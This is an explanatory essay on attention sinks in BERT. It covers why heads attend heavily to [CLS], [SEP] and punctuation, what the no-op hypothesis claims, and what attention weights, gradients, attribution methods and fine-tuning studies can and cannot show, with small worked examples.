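# Why BERT's Attention Heads Attend to [CLS], [SEP] and Punctuation, and Whether That Attention Does Anything

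## How a BERT attention head works, and what [CLS] and [SEP] are

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. It takes in a passage of text and produces a vector for every token (a word or a piece of a word). Each vector depends on the tokens around it, and people use these vectors to classify reviews, find answers in a document or pick out names. BERT computes them in a stack of layers. Within a layer, information passes between tokens only through the attention heads, each of which takes a weighted average over all the tokens of the text. The weights are easy to extract and plot, and researchers began to interpret them as showing which words BERT connects. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) complicated this interpretation in *What Does BERT Look At?* They found that much of the weight goes to two marker tokens, [CLS] and [SEP], and to full stops and commas, and speculated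 that this is how a head does nothing, a "no-op".

### The model, its training and its input

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes two sizes of the model. BERT-base, which Clark and colleagues examined, has 12 layers of 12 heads (144 in all), about 110 million parameters, and a vector of 768 numbers for each token. BERT-large has 24 layers of 16 heads and 340 million parameters. In both, every token can attend to every other, including a marker at the very end. In the GPT models, a token can attend only to itself and the tokens to its left, so the first token is the only one that every position can attend to.

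Google trained BERT on 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia, using two tasks at once. In the first, the training program picks 15% of the tokens at random and BERT has to predict what they were. The program replaces 80% of the picked tokens with a mask marker and 10% with a random word, for example turning "my dog is hairy" into "my dog is apple". It leaves the remaining 10% unchanged. This task trains BERT to produce vectors that reflect the surrounding words, because those words are the only information it has about a missing original.

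The second task is next-sentence prediction. BERT receives two spans of text and predicts whether the second followed the first in the source. It did in half of the pairs, such as "the man went to the store" and "he bought a gallon of milk". In the rest, the second span comes from somewhere else, such as "penguins are flightless birds". A "sentence" here is any stretch of continuous text, usually much longer than an actual sentence.

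The markers belong to the input format. [CLS] goes in front of the text and [SEP] goes after each span, so a pair looks like this:

[CLS] paragraph 1 [SEP] paragraph 2 [SEP]

A single text has one [CLS] and one [SEP]. The format has not changed since, and the current *BERT* documentation page in Hugging Face's widely used software library gives the same two patterns. Each token enters the first layer as the sum of three learned vectors, one for the token itself, one for the span it belongs to and one for its position. A [SEP] therefore starts out nearly the same in every text, and it can pick up information about a particular text only through attention as it passes through the layers.

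BERT uses the final vector at [CLS] for next-sentence prediction and, after fine-tuning (further training on one labelled task), for classification. Devlin and colleagues warn that without fine-tuning this vector is not a meaningful summary of the sentence. The training program never masks [SEP], so BERT predicts nothing from its final vector in either pre-training task. Training therefore shapes what happens at [SEP] only through the effect [SEP] has on other tokens. This difference is a reason to be careful with results that group the two markers together as "special tokens".

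### From queries and keys to a head's output

The design of the heads comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the Transformer, the type of network to which BERT belongs. A head has three learned matrices. They turn each token's 768 numbers into three shorter vectors of 64 numbers: a query, a key and a value. To update token *i*, the head takes the dot product of *i*'s query with the key of every token *j* in the text, *i* itself included, and divides by the square root of 64, which is 8. The result is a score, $s_{ij}$. The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights:

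$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(s_{ik})}$$

The head averages the value vectors of all the tokens with these weights, and an output matrix maps this 64-number average back to 768 numbers.

In the original description the output matrix comes last and acts on all the heads side by side. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, pointed out that one can just as well apply each head's share of it to every value vector first and average afterwards, since matrix multiplication is linear. The output of one head for token *i* is then

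$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector of token *j* as it enters the layer, $W^V$ and $b^V$ are the matrix and the constant that produce the value vector, and $W^O$ is the head's part of the output matrix. The head multiplies each transformed vector $f(x_j)$ by its attention weight and adds up the results. The contribution of token *j* is the length of its weighted vector.

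Written this way, the formula separates the weight $\alpha_{ij}$, which depends on both the attending token and the token receiving attention, from the transformed vector, which depends only on the receiving token. A plot of attention weights leaves out the transformed vector, so a high weight alone is weak evidence that a token adds much to the output. If a head gives [SEP] a very short transformed vector, it is equally short for every token attending to that [SEP], and a weight of 0.9 on it may then add less than a weight of 0.05 on an ordinary noun.

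### Why the weight has to go somewhere

Softmax takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, so the attention weights from one token sum to 1. Exponentials are always positive, so every weight is too. A weight can come very close to zero but cannot reach it, because an exact zero would need an infinite gap between two scores (Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort, 2023, *Quantizable Transformers*).

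The weights in a row must sum to 1, and this matters more here than the fact that none of them can be exactly zero. Only differences between scores affect the weights, so subtracting 100 from every score in the row does not change them. Giving every token a low score therefore does not switch the head off. If all the scores are equal, the head returns the plain average of the tokens' value vectors, with a weight of 1/128 on each in a 128-token text. This average is not necessarily small.

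A softmax head can still produce an output near zero in two ways. The transformed vectors can cancel one another in the sum, but they would have to balance fairly exactly for each new text. Or the head can put nearly all its weight on a token whose transformed vector is short.

Ordinary words are poorly suited to that second role. If a head is useful because it carries information from nouns to verbs, its transformed vectors for nouns have to be long enough to make a difference at the verb. A noun's vector is the same whichever token attends to it, so a preposition that attends to the noun receives the same information. A marker that holds nothing other tokens need can have a short vector without making the head less useful.

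*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves a version of this argument for a much simpler model. In its artificial task, the model must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the first, at one "trigger" position and zero at every other position. The first token is a fixed marker with no content. For a single layer of softmax attention, the paper proves that as the error goes to zero, the weight on that first token must approach 1 at every position except the trigger. The proof is by contradiction. If the model put noticeable weight on a content token at a position where the output must be zero, that token's transformed vector would have to be close to zero. The model then could not output the correct average at the trigger position, because that average includes such tokens.

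Ran-Milo also constructed a head whose weights do not have to sum to one. It replaces softmax with ReLU, which turns negative scores into zeros, and solves the same task with no weight on the first token. So the sum-to-one constraint produces the pattern, not the task.

The result does not transfer directly to BERT. The model in the proof attends only leftwards, and the theorem is much weaker for models with several layers, where it shows only that some layer puts nearly all its weight on the marker at some position. Most importantly, the task is constructed so that the right answer is zero nearly everywhere. Measurements are needed to tell whether BERT's heads face anything like it.

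### The residual connection and the meaning of "no-op"

A head can output zero without erasing the token's vector, because a residual connection adds the layer's input to its output. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced residual connections in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* to train very deep image networks. Their layers compute some function *F* of the input *x* and pass on *F*(*x*) + *x*. They argued that if the best a layer can do is leave its input unchanged, it is easier for training to push *F* to zero than to teach a stack of layers to copy the input.

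In BERT the sum of the 12 heads' outputs plays the part of *F*. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, write the whole attention step as

$$\tilde{x}_i = \mathrm{LN}\big(\mathrm{ATTN}(x_i, X) + x_i\big)$$

where ATTN is that sum, computed over all the token vectors *X*, and LN is layer normalization, which shifts and rescales the 768 numbers to a standard range and then applies a learned scale and offset. If every head outputs zero for token *i*, what goes on is $x_i$ itself, rescaled.

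A head performs a no-op when it uses attention to leave a token's representation almost unchanged. The head must put its weight somewhere because the weights sum to 1, but the residual connection preserves the token's representation when the head's output is near zero. Ran-Milo uses the strict sense of no-op, in which the head writes the zero vector. Bondarenko and colleagues describe a "soft" no-update, which adds a little noise to the token. This is the most one should expect of a softmax head, since the other tokens always keep some weight. A no-op is also specific to one head at one token. The other 11 heads in the layer may still update that token, and the feed-forward network that follows, which processes each token separately, changes it in any case.

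Small changes to a token are normal in BERT, so leaving a token "almost unchanged" does not mean a head is idle. Kobayashi and colleagues (2021) measured how much of a token's vector after the attention step comes from other tokens and how much from the token itself. In BERT-base, other tokens contributed 18.8% on average, whereas some earlier work had assumed half. Most of the vector comes through the residual path, even when the heads are doing ordinary work. To tell whether a head is idle, one has to compare its output with what the same head adds on other occasions.

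### An example with three tokens

The numbers in the following example are invented, and each value is a single number instead of a vector. A head updates one word by attending to a noun, a verb and [SEP].

| Token | Attention weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| noun | 0.1 | 3 | 0.30 |
| verb | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| [SEP] | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 |

The output is the sum of the last column, 0.48. Scores of 0, 0 and about 2.08 would give these weights, since their exponentials are 1, 1 and 8.

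[SEP] has 80% of the weight but contributes only 0.08 of the head's output of 0.48. Removing that contribution and leaving everything else unchanged lowers the output to 0.40. Removing [SEP] from the text before the softmax step has a much larger effect. The scores of the noun and the verb stay the same, but their weights rise to 0.5 each because the weights must sum to 1, and the output rises to 2.0. The weight on [SEP] therefore reduces the output to about a quarter of what it would be without [SEP], even though [SEP] itself adds very little to it.

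For any head of this kind, write *w* for the weight on [SEP], *s* for its value and *m* for what the output would be without it. Then

$$\text{output} = (1-w)\,m + w\,s$$

which here is 0.2 × 2.0 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.48. The first term is the volume control. The second is whatever [SEP] itself puts in, and the no-op reading requires it to be small. If the value of [SEP] were 5 instead of 0.1, with the same three weights, the output would be 4.4, and a plot of the attention weights would look exactly the same.

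The residual connection adds the word's own number to the head's output. If that number is 10, the result is 10.48 with [SEP] in the text and 12 without it. Two experimenters could reasonably disagree about whether the attention to [SEP] "does anything" if one measured the 0.08 that [SEP] adds to the output and the other measured the drop in output from 2.0 to 0.48 when [SEP] is present.

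## Attention weights and gradients in BERT: the first no-op proposal

Clark and colleagues based the no-op proposal on two measurements, the attention weights and the gradient of BERT's training loss with respect to those weights. They did not measure the transformed vectors, so they had to infer that [SEP] adds little to a head's output (the amount that was 0.08 in the three-token example). Some steps of that inference are much stronger than others.

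### Where the weight goes, layer by layer

Clark and colleagues ran BERT-base on 1,000 random segments of Wikipedia and saved the attention weights of all 144 heads. The segments had the same format as in BERT's pre-training, except that no words were masked. Each contained two consecutive paragraphs, cut to at most 128 tokens in all. Their code and data, released as *attention analysis*, include these attention maps, so anyone can analyze them in other ways.

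They averaged the weight each head gives to each type of token. Heads in the early layers attend a lot to [CLS], heads in the middle layers to [SEP], and heads in the deep layers to full stops and commas. These few tokens often receive more than half of a head's weight. In layers 6 to 10, [SEP] alone receives over half of BERT's attention. Most of the segments are 128 tokens long and contain two [SEP] tokens, so an even spread would give the pair 1/64 of the weight. The actual share is more than 32 times that.

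Four heads, in layers 2, 4, 7 and 8, instead put more than half of their weight on the previous token, and five heads in layers 1 to 6 put more than half on the next token. A few heads, mostly in the lower layers, spread their weight so broadly that no word gets more than about 10%, and their output is roughly an average of the whole text.

The main results come from the cased version of BERT, which distinguishes capital letters. Clark and colleagues found a similar pattern in the uncased version, so the pattern is probably not an accident of one training run. But comparing the two versions can't show which feature of the training produces the pattern, because both use the same markers and masking procedure.

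### Head 8-10 and the words it does not apply to

The most intuitive evidence for the no-op comes from heads that track grammar. Clark and colleagues ran BERT on *Wall Street Journal* sentences that people had annotated for grammar. For each head, they found the other word that each word attended to most and checked whether the two stood in a given grammatical relation. In head 8-10 (layer 8, head 10), 86.8% of direct objects attend most to their verb, as "book" does to "read" in "read the book". Always picking the word two positions to the left finds the verb 40.0% of the time.

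Most words are not direct objects, but the attention weights of head 8-10 still have to sum to 1 for them. Clark and colleagues report that words other than nouns mostly attend to [SEP] in this head. They saw the same pattern in other heads with a recognizable function, which led them to speculate that heads attend to [SEP] when their function does not apply.

Other researchers have since seen similar behaviour. One head plotted in *The Topological BERT* (2022) puts all its attention on [SEP] if the input word is not a verb. *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models* (2024) studied a model that scores how well a document matches a search query. In the model's earlier layers, unimportant tokens attend heavily to [SEP], while repeat occurrences of relevant words do not.

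So the weight on [SEP] depends on the attending word, as I would expect from a no-op. This is limited evidence, mainly because the weights would look the same if [SEP] supplied something useful to every word that is not a noun. Clark and colleagues also describe the non-nouns from example plots, and the 86.8% covers only direct objects, so it doesn't measure how consistently the other words attend to [SEP]. Nor does the head's function apply to the many nouns that are subjects or follow a preposition.

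### Does [SEP] store information about the segment?

Clark and colleagues considered whether [SEP] might collect information about the whole segment, which other tokens then read by attending to it. They doubted this because [SEP] would have to attend broadly over the segment to collect that information, but heads processing a [SEP] put more than 90% of their attention weight on that token and the other [SEP].

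This is good evidence that [SEP] collects little once it attends mainly to itself, but the attention weights do not rule out that it collects something earlier. In the first layers, most of the weight does not yet go to [SEP], and some heads average over the whole text. [SEP] could pick up a rough summary there, which the residual connection would carry through the later layers. Heavy self-attention would then keep the summary intact, and other tokens would get it through their heavy attention to [SEP] in layers 6 to 10.

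[SEP] does hold some information about its sentence. In *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*, Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar (2021) trained a small model, called a probe, to estimate a sentence's word count from the average of its BERT token vectors, excluding [CLS]. After rounding, the estimates were correct for 91% of sentences with first-layer vectors and 44% with last-layer vectors. They then used gradients to trace the estimates back to individual tokens. In the higher layers, [SEP] and the full stop contributed most. The vectors of these two tokens still formed clear patterns according to their position in the sentence, while those of "the" and "and" did not.

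I think this result fits the no-op reading about as well as the storage reading. When the input is a single sentence, the position of the final [SEP] practically gives the length, so [SEP] has this information in its position vector from the start and does not need to collect it. If [SEP] mostly attends to itself in later layers, it should also keep more of its initial vector than a word that constantly takes in information from its neighbours. The probe shows only that a model trained for the purpose can extract the length from [SEP], not that any head in BERT uses it.

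Further training can make [SEP] store information about a sentence. In *Pretrained Language Models for Sequential Sentence Classification*, Cohan, Beltagy and colleagues (2019) labelled each sentence of a scientific abstract as background, method, result or another category. They put a [SEP] after every sentence, ran the whole abstract through a version of BERT pre-trained on scientific text, and classified each sentence from the vector of its [SEP]. After fine-tuning, this reached an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 83.1 on computer science abstracts, compared with 78.8 for a baseline that encoded the sentences one at a time and used [CLS]. Cohan and colleagues suggest, as an intuition, that [SEP] already learns about sentence structure in pre-training. But they also found that an extra marker at the start of each sentence worked about as well, which suggests that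 the result comes mostly from fine-tuning.

Work on later language models has returned to the same idea. *SepLLM* (2024) argues that separators such as commas and full stops naturally summarize the segment before them. In its models trained from scratch, each token can attend only to its near neighbours, the separators and the first tokens of the text, which forces the model to condense each segment into its separator. The training method in *Sep-Latent* (2026) gradually weakens attention to the steps of a written-out chain of reasoning, so that the information has to pass through separator tokens. Both methods restrict the other routes information could take, whereas in BERT's pre-training every word can attend directly to every other word and would gain nothing from a summary at [SEP].

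### What the gradient of an attention weight measures

Clark and colleagues also tested whether attention to [SEP] affects BERT's outputs. They computed the gradient of the masked-word loss with respect to each attention weight. The loss measures how badly BERT predicts the masked words, and the gradient is the rate at which the loss changes when one weight changes slightly. They used only the gradient's size, not its sign. From layer 5 on, where attention to [SEP] becomes high, the gradients for that attention become very small. They concluded that attending more or less to [SEP] does not substantially change BERT's outputs.

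The formula for a head's output, $y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$, shows what this gradient consists of. If $\alpha_{ij}$ rises by a small amount ε and the other weights stay where they are, the output changes by ε$f(x_j)$. Write $g_i$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the output $y_i$. Then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha_{ij}} = g_i \cdot f(x_j)$$

So the gradient for a weight is the dot product of $g_i$, the loss gradient at the head's output, with the transformed vector of the token that receives the attention. $g_i$ is the same for every *j* and for all 12 heads in the layer, because BERT adds up the heads' outputs before doing anything else with them. For a given attending token, any difference between the gradient for [SEP] and the gradient for a noun must therefore come from their transformed vectors.

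This makes the gradient a better test than the attention weights of whether other tokens get any information from [SEP]. If [SEP] held a summary that mattered for predicting words, its transformed vector should have a noticeable component along $g_i$, and the gradient should not be very small. The result therefore partly answers the question the 90% figure left open, but only for the masked-word task. Clark and colleagues did not report gradients for next-sentence prediction, where a summary of each span would be most useful.

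A dot product can be small because the transformed vector is short, as the no-op reading requires, or because the vector is long but points in a direction that hardly affects the loss. Measuring the vector's length distinguishes the two cases, and Kobayashi and colleagues later found on the same data that [SEP] contributes little.

#### A small gradient on a large weight

The gradient gives the effect per unit of weight, and [SEP] has a lot of weight. If the two [SEP] tokens share half of a row in a 128-token segment, each gets 0.25, and the other 126 tokens get about 0.004 each on average. The gradient for [SEP] would have to be more than 60 times smaller than the gradient for an average word for [SEP] to add as little as that word. In the three-token example, [SEP] has a tenth of the verb's value but contributes nearly as much.

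Clark and colleagues cite *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) for their gradient measure. That paper treats the gradient times the input as a reasonable starting point for attributing a prediction to its inputs. Here, that would be the gradient times the attention weight.

#### Weights that must sum to 1

A small gradient does not imply that attending "more or less" to [SEP] makes little difference. The derivation above changes one weight and holds the others fixed, but in a softmax head, any weight taken from [SEP] must go to other tokens.

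In the three-token example, the sensitivity of the output to the weight on [SEP] is the value of [SEP], 0.1. Lowering only that weight by 0.1 would change the output by 0.01. Moving 0.1 of weight from [SEP] to the noun changes the weights to 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7 and raises the output from 0.48 to 0.77. This change of 0.29 is 29 times as large as the change from lowering the [SEP] weight alone.

One can include the sum-to-one constraint by taking the gradient with respect to the scores that go into the softmax, since a head can change those one at a time. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) uses the standard derivative of softmax for a related purpose: when the score of token *j* rises, the weight on *j* rises at the rate $\alpha_j(1-\alpha_j)$, and the weight on any other token *k* falls at the rate $\alpha_k\alpha_j$. Adding up the effects on the head's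 output gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{ij}} = \alpha_{ij}\; g_i \cdot \big(f(x_j) - y_i\big)$$

The transformed vector of the token no longer appears by itself. What counts is how far it lies from the head's current output. For the three-token example, the two kinds of gradient of the output are:

| Token | Attention weight | Gradient with respect to the weight | Gradient with respect to the score |
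|---|---|---|---|
| noun | 0.1 | 3 | 0.252 |
| verb | 0.1 | 1 | 0.052 |
| [SEP] | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.304 |

[SEP] has the smallest gradient in the third column and the largest in magnitude in the fourth. Its score affects the output more than either word's score does, and the effect is negative because raising the score shrinks the head's whole output. The three numbers in the last column sum to zero because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the output.

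This does not count against the no-op proposal. If a head attends to [SEP] as a no-op, the gradient for the weight on [SEP] should be small, because [SEP] adds nothing to the output. The gradient for the score of [SEP] may well be large, because the score also controls how much the other tokens contribute. Clark and colleagues measured only the gradient for the weight but worded their conclusion as if they had measured both. Their result supports the claim that [SEP] adds little to the output, but it cannot show whether BERT would behave differently if its heads attended less to [SEP].

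#### Gradients are local

Even the gradient with respect to the scores can be close to zero when attention to [SEP] is suppressing most of the output. If *w* is the weight on [SEP], *s* its value and *m* the output without it, the gradient of the output with respect to the score of [SEP] is $w(1-w)(s-m)$. At a weight of 0.8, this is the −0.304 in the table. At a weight of 0.99, it is about −0.019, so a small change in the score barely changes the output. But removing [SEP] from the text would raise the output from 0.119 to 2.0.

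Sundararajan and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of gradients. Their example is the function 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*), which rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, although the output is 1 higher than at *x* = 0. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight path from a neutral baseline to the actual input and multiplies this average by the difference between input and baseline. The resulting scores add up exactly to the change in the output.

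Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, applied the method to attention weights. They scaled all the weights of a layer from zero to their actual values in 20 steps and averaged the gradient along the way. One plot shows a head from a BERT model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence contradicts another. The weights on [SEP] are relatively large, but their attribution scores are low, and the prediction "contradiction" depends most on the link between "don't" in one sentence and "I know" in the other. They also checked the scores by removing heads. Removing the two heads with the highest attribution scores in every layer caused an extreme drop in accuracy, while removing the heads with the highest average attention weights had a much smaller effect.

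This deals with the flat regions and takes the size of the weight into account, but it does not deal with the sum-to-one constraint, because the path starts at a layer whose attention weights are all zero, which softmax cannot produce. In the three-token example, the method would give the noun 0.30, the verb 0.10 and [SEP] 0.08, which are their contributions. The low score for [SEP] in Hao and colleagues' plot and Clark and colleagues' gradients therefore support the same limited conclusion, that little comes from [SEP] itself.

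### Why [SEP], full stops and commas?

A head could put unneeded attention weight on any token with a short transformed vector. Clark and colleagues suggest that BERT uses [SEP] and [CLS] because they are in every input and the training program never masks them, and full stops and commas because they are the most common tokens in the data apart from "the".

The masking argument makes sense to me for [SEP]. A fallback is only useful if it is always there, and pre-training can replace any ordinary token with a mask marker or a random word. But pre-training also masks full stops and commas, so they would have to qualify through frequency alone. "The" is at least as common as a comma, yet Clark and colleagues do not list it among the tokens that draw heavy attention. A likely reason is that "the" carries grammatical information about the noun after it, whereas a comma is less informative for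 a typical word. If so, frequency alone is not enough to make a token a fallback, though Clark and colleagues did not test this.

Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, found a possible mechanism. In BERT-base, two of the 768 dimensions of the token vectors, 308 and 381, hold outlier activations, values far larger than the rest. When Puccetti and colleagues ran BERT on Wikipedia text, the size of these values correlated with how often each token occurs in text like BERT's pre-training data, much more strongly than for randomly chosen dimensions. For dimension 381, the correlation peaked in the middle layers. The overall trend held without [CLS] and [SEP], so these two tokens alone do not produce it.

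They then switched the two positions off by setting 48 of BERT's 110 million parameters to zero. The tenth layer's attention maps lost their vertical bars, the columns in which nearly every token attends to the same marker or punctuation mark. Puccetti and colleagues point out that the diagonal patterns in these maps were already there and stood out more only because softmax had redistributed the weight.

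This suggests that BERT's vectors carry a rough signal of how common a token is, and that heads use the signal to choose which tokens to put their weight on. But the intervention cut accuracy on a standard test of inference between sentences from 84.5% to 58.4%, while zeroing two random positions changed nothing. A model this damaged may lose its attention patterns for other reasons, and the attention maps shown come from one example. The link between frequency and the outlier values is also a correlation, so frequency may not cause them.

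### [CLS] is a different case

Clark and colleagues' evidence does not support extending the no-op reading from [SEP] to [CLS], although both draw heavy attention and neither is ever masked. Their gradient plot has separate curves for [SEP], for full stops and commas, and for other tokens, but none for [CLS]. Attention to [CLS] is also highest in the early layers, before the gradients for [SEP] become small.

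In the last layer, [CLS] also spreads its attention more widely than the average token. Clark and colleagues measured this spread using entropy, $-\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\ln\alpha_{ij}$, which is 0 when all the weight is on one token and ln *n* when it is spread evenly over *n* tokens. In most layers the entropy from [CLS] is close to the average over all tokens. In the last layer it is 3.89 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), equivalent to an even spread over about 49 tokens. The maximum for a 128-token segment is 4.85. They explain this by next-sentence prediction, for which [CLS] has to gather information from the whole input. [SEP], by contrast, attends narrowly, with over 90% of its weight on the [SEP] tokens.

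Hao and colleagues saw something consistent with this in their fine-tuned models, where almost all the connections between [CLS] and other tokens in the last layer had positive attribution scores. Both results concern what [CLS] receives in the last layer, and no later head can pass that information to other tokens. Neither result shows whether a word in layer 2 gets a useful summary or next to nothing when it attends to [CLS].

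### Leaving special tokens out of the analysis

Once researchers had reason to think that attention to special tokens did nothing, many removed it from their analyses. Clark and colleagues ignored [SEP] and [CLS] when they scored heads on grammar by finding the word with the most weight, and noted that this made no significant difference to the accuracy of most heads. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020), which presents a method for picking out the words that justify a prediction, uses the attention from [CLS] to each word and leaves out the weights on special tokens. *Opening the Black Box* (2023), a study of BERT on non-language tasks, hides the special tokens, citing the null-operation explanation, and rescales the remaining weights to make subtle patterns easier to see.

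In *A Primer in BERTology*, a review of more than 150 studies of BERT, Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky (2020) object to studying only the attention between words, as Lin and colleagues and Htut and colleagues did in 2019. They argue that if attention to special tokens matters when BERT runs, conclusions drawn from the attention between words alone are not warranted. They add that [CLS] may hold a representation of the whole sentence, so researchers who fail to find complete syntactic trees in the attention between words, as Htut and colleagues did, may be missing the part stored in [CLS].

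Suppose a head gives 0.96 of its weight to [SEP], 0.03 to a noun and 0.01 to a verb, with the same values as in the three-token example. If we drop [SEP] and rescale the other weights, the noun has 75% of the weight and the verb 25%, and the plot shows a strong link to the noun. The rescaled weights would give an output of 2.5, but the head actually outputs about 0.2. Rescaling is harmless for Clark and colleagues' grammar test, because they only asked which word got the most weight. But for any claim about how strongly BERT connects two words, it hides the difference between a head that is on and one that is almost off.

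The weights on [SEP] can even be the informative part. *The Topological BERT* treats each attention map as a graph of connected tokens and trains classifiers on the shapes of these graphs. Almost all of the heads that mattered most to the classifiers had high values in the [SEP] column. The researchers suggest that the useful information may be in which tokens connect to [SEP]. For example, if a head attends to [SEP] whenever the word is not a verb, its [SEP] column shows which words are not verbs, and an analysis that drops the column loses that information.

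## BERT after fine-tuning, and BERT on program code

Clark and colleagues examined BERT before any fine-tuning, on Wikipedia text similar to its training data. Most people fine-tune BERT on a labelled task, and some train it on something other than English prose. If heads attend to [SEP] because softmax forces them to put their weight somewhere, the pattern should not depend on Wikipedia text or on training to predict masked words.

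### Five kinds of attention map

Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, fine-tuned the uncased BERT-base on seven tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests. In SST-2, the model labels a single sentence as positive or negative. In the other six, it takes two texts and judges whether two sentences (MRPC) or two questions (QQP) mean the same thing, how similar two sentences are (STS-B), whether one text follows from another (RTE and MNLI), or whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI).

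From looking through the attention maps by eye, they settled on five classes:

- Vertical: nearly all tokens attend to the same few tokens, mainly [CLS] and [SEP], which shows up as stripes.
- Diagonal: each token attends to the one before or after it.
- Vertical and diagonal: a mixture of these two.
- Block: in two-sentence inputs, tokens attend within their own sentence.
- Heterogeneous: everything else.

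They labelled about 400 maps by hand, of which 30% were vertical. They then trained a small image classifier on the labels and ran it on up to 1,000 validation examples per task. The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.86 "on the annotated dataset". It is unclear from the paper whether this dataset includes maps the classifier was trained on. If it does, the classifier would do worse on new maps.

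The heterogeneous class made up between 32% (MRPC) and 61% (QQP) of the total. Kovaleva and colleagues treat this as an upper bound on the share of heads that carry linguistic structure, beyond attending to neighbours and separators. The later review by Rogers and colleagues, three of whom also wrote the 2019 paper, concludes that most heads encode nothing linguistically interesting. It puts the heterogeneous share at less than 50%, which fits MRPC but not QQP.

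The upper bound is also uncertain, because heads with vertical or diagonal maps can track grammatical relations. In head 8-10, direct objects attend to their verbs and most other words attend to [SEP]. Its map would be a strong stripe with a few dark cells elsewhere, so the classifier would probably label it vertical. When Kovaleva and colleagues searched for heads that link verbs to subjects or nouns to pronouns, the candidates all had diagonal maps, because English tends to put such words close together.

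Which tokens the stripes fall on matters more for the no-op explanation. Kovaleva and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning might produce stripes on words that are useful for the task, so they checked nouns, verbs, pronouns, subjects, objects and negation words. For each head, they added up the weight a token received from all the others and divided by the length of the input. On all seven tasks, the stripes came almost entirely from [CLS] in the earlier layers and [SEP] in the later ones. After fine-tuning, some heads attended more to nouns and direct objects (on MRPC, RTE and QQP) or to negation words (on QNLI), but these weights were negligible next to those on [CLS] and [SEP]. They did not check full stops and commas, so this experiment doesn't show whether the attention to punctuation survives fine-tuning.

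Kovaleva and colleagues did find attention to punctuation in a separate check of the last layer, where they looked at what [CLS], the token the classifier reads, attends to. On four of the seven tasks, [CLS] attends most to [SEP]. On STS-B, RTE and QNLI, it attends most to punctuation, judging by manual inspection.

If attention to [SEP] is a no-op, many heads in the last layer barely change [CLS], so [CLS] must already hold most of the information the classifier needs before that layer. But [SEP] could also learn to hold some of that information during fine-tuning, because the training signal from the label reaches it through [CLS]. It did learn to do so when Cohan and colleagues trained a classifier directly on [SEP] vectors. The attention weights would look the same under either explanation.

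### Why the pattern survives fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes most of BERT's attention only slightly. Kovaleva and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare each head's attention map before and after fine-tuning. The last two layers changed the most on every task except QQP. Fine-tuning lasted only three passes through the data. Most of the heavy attention to [SEP] in layers 6 to 10 is therefore probably left over from pre-training, and Kovaleva and colleagues attribute the stripes in the attention maps to the pre-training tasks.

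The pattern's survival is therefore weak evidence about its purpose. Useful attention would survive, but so would attention that did nothing, because nothing in fine-tuning would remove it.

A better test would use a model that was never pre-trained. Kovaleva and colleagues trained such models from random weights. These scored lower than the pre-trained models on every task (80.5% against 92% on SST-2, for example), but the paper reports only their scores, not their attention patterns. Stripes on [SEP] in a model trained only on sentiment labels would have been good evidence that pre-training isn't the cause.

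The weight on [SEP] is higher on SST-2 than on the other tasks. Kovaleva and colleagues attribute this to the number of [SEP] tokens, since a single sentence has one and a pair has two. This is what one would expect if heads have a certain amount of surplus weight that is divided among the available markers. A figure for "attention to [SEP]" therefore depends on how many [SEP] tokens the input has and whether their weights are added together.

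*Table Search Using a Deep Contextualized Language Model* (2020) fine-tunes BERT to find tables that match a query, using inputs that can contain many [SEP] tokens. All five classes of attention map appear again. The smallest cosine similarity between the [SEP] tokens is 0.78 in the first layer and rises close to 1 in the higher layers.

If each [SEP] stored a summary of the segment before it, their vectors should stay different, so their similarity counts against the storage idea. This evidence isn't decisive, because Puccetti and colleagues found outlier activations in BERT. Two vectors that share one or two very large values have a cosine similarity near 1 even if the rest of their 768 values differ, and a head's value matrix could still pick up those differences.

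### Disabling heads by making their attention uniform

Kovaleva and colleagues also tested which heads matter for each task. They disabled a head by setting all its attention weights to 1/*L*, where *L* is the number of tokens in the input, so that every token attends equally to all tokens.

Disabling some heads lowered the score, but on every task, disabling certain other heads raised it. The largest gain from disabling one head ranged from 0.1% on STS-B to 1.2% on MRPC. Disabling the whole first layer, by making the attention of all 12 heads uniform, raised the score on RTE by 3.2%. On QNLI and MNLI, disabling a layer lowered the score by up to 0.2%.

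A uniform head still outputs the average of the transformed vectors, so it adds the same vector to every token in the text. Removing attention to [SEP] along with everything else does little harm, but that doesn't show that attention to [SEP] makes no difference.

In the three-token example, "disabling" the head by setting all three weights to 1/3 raises its output from 0.48 to 1.37. A head that really was performing a no-op on most words would have the largest change in output under this test, relative to its original output.

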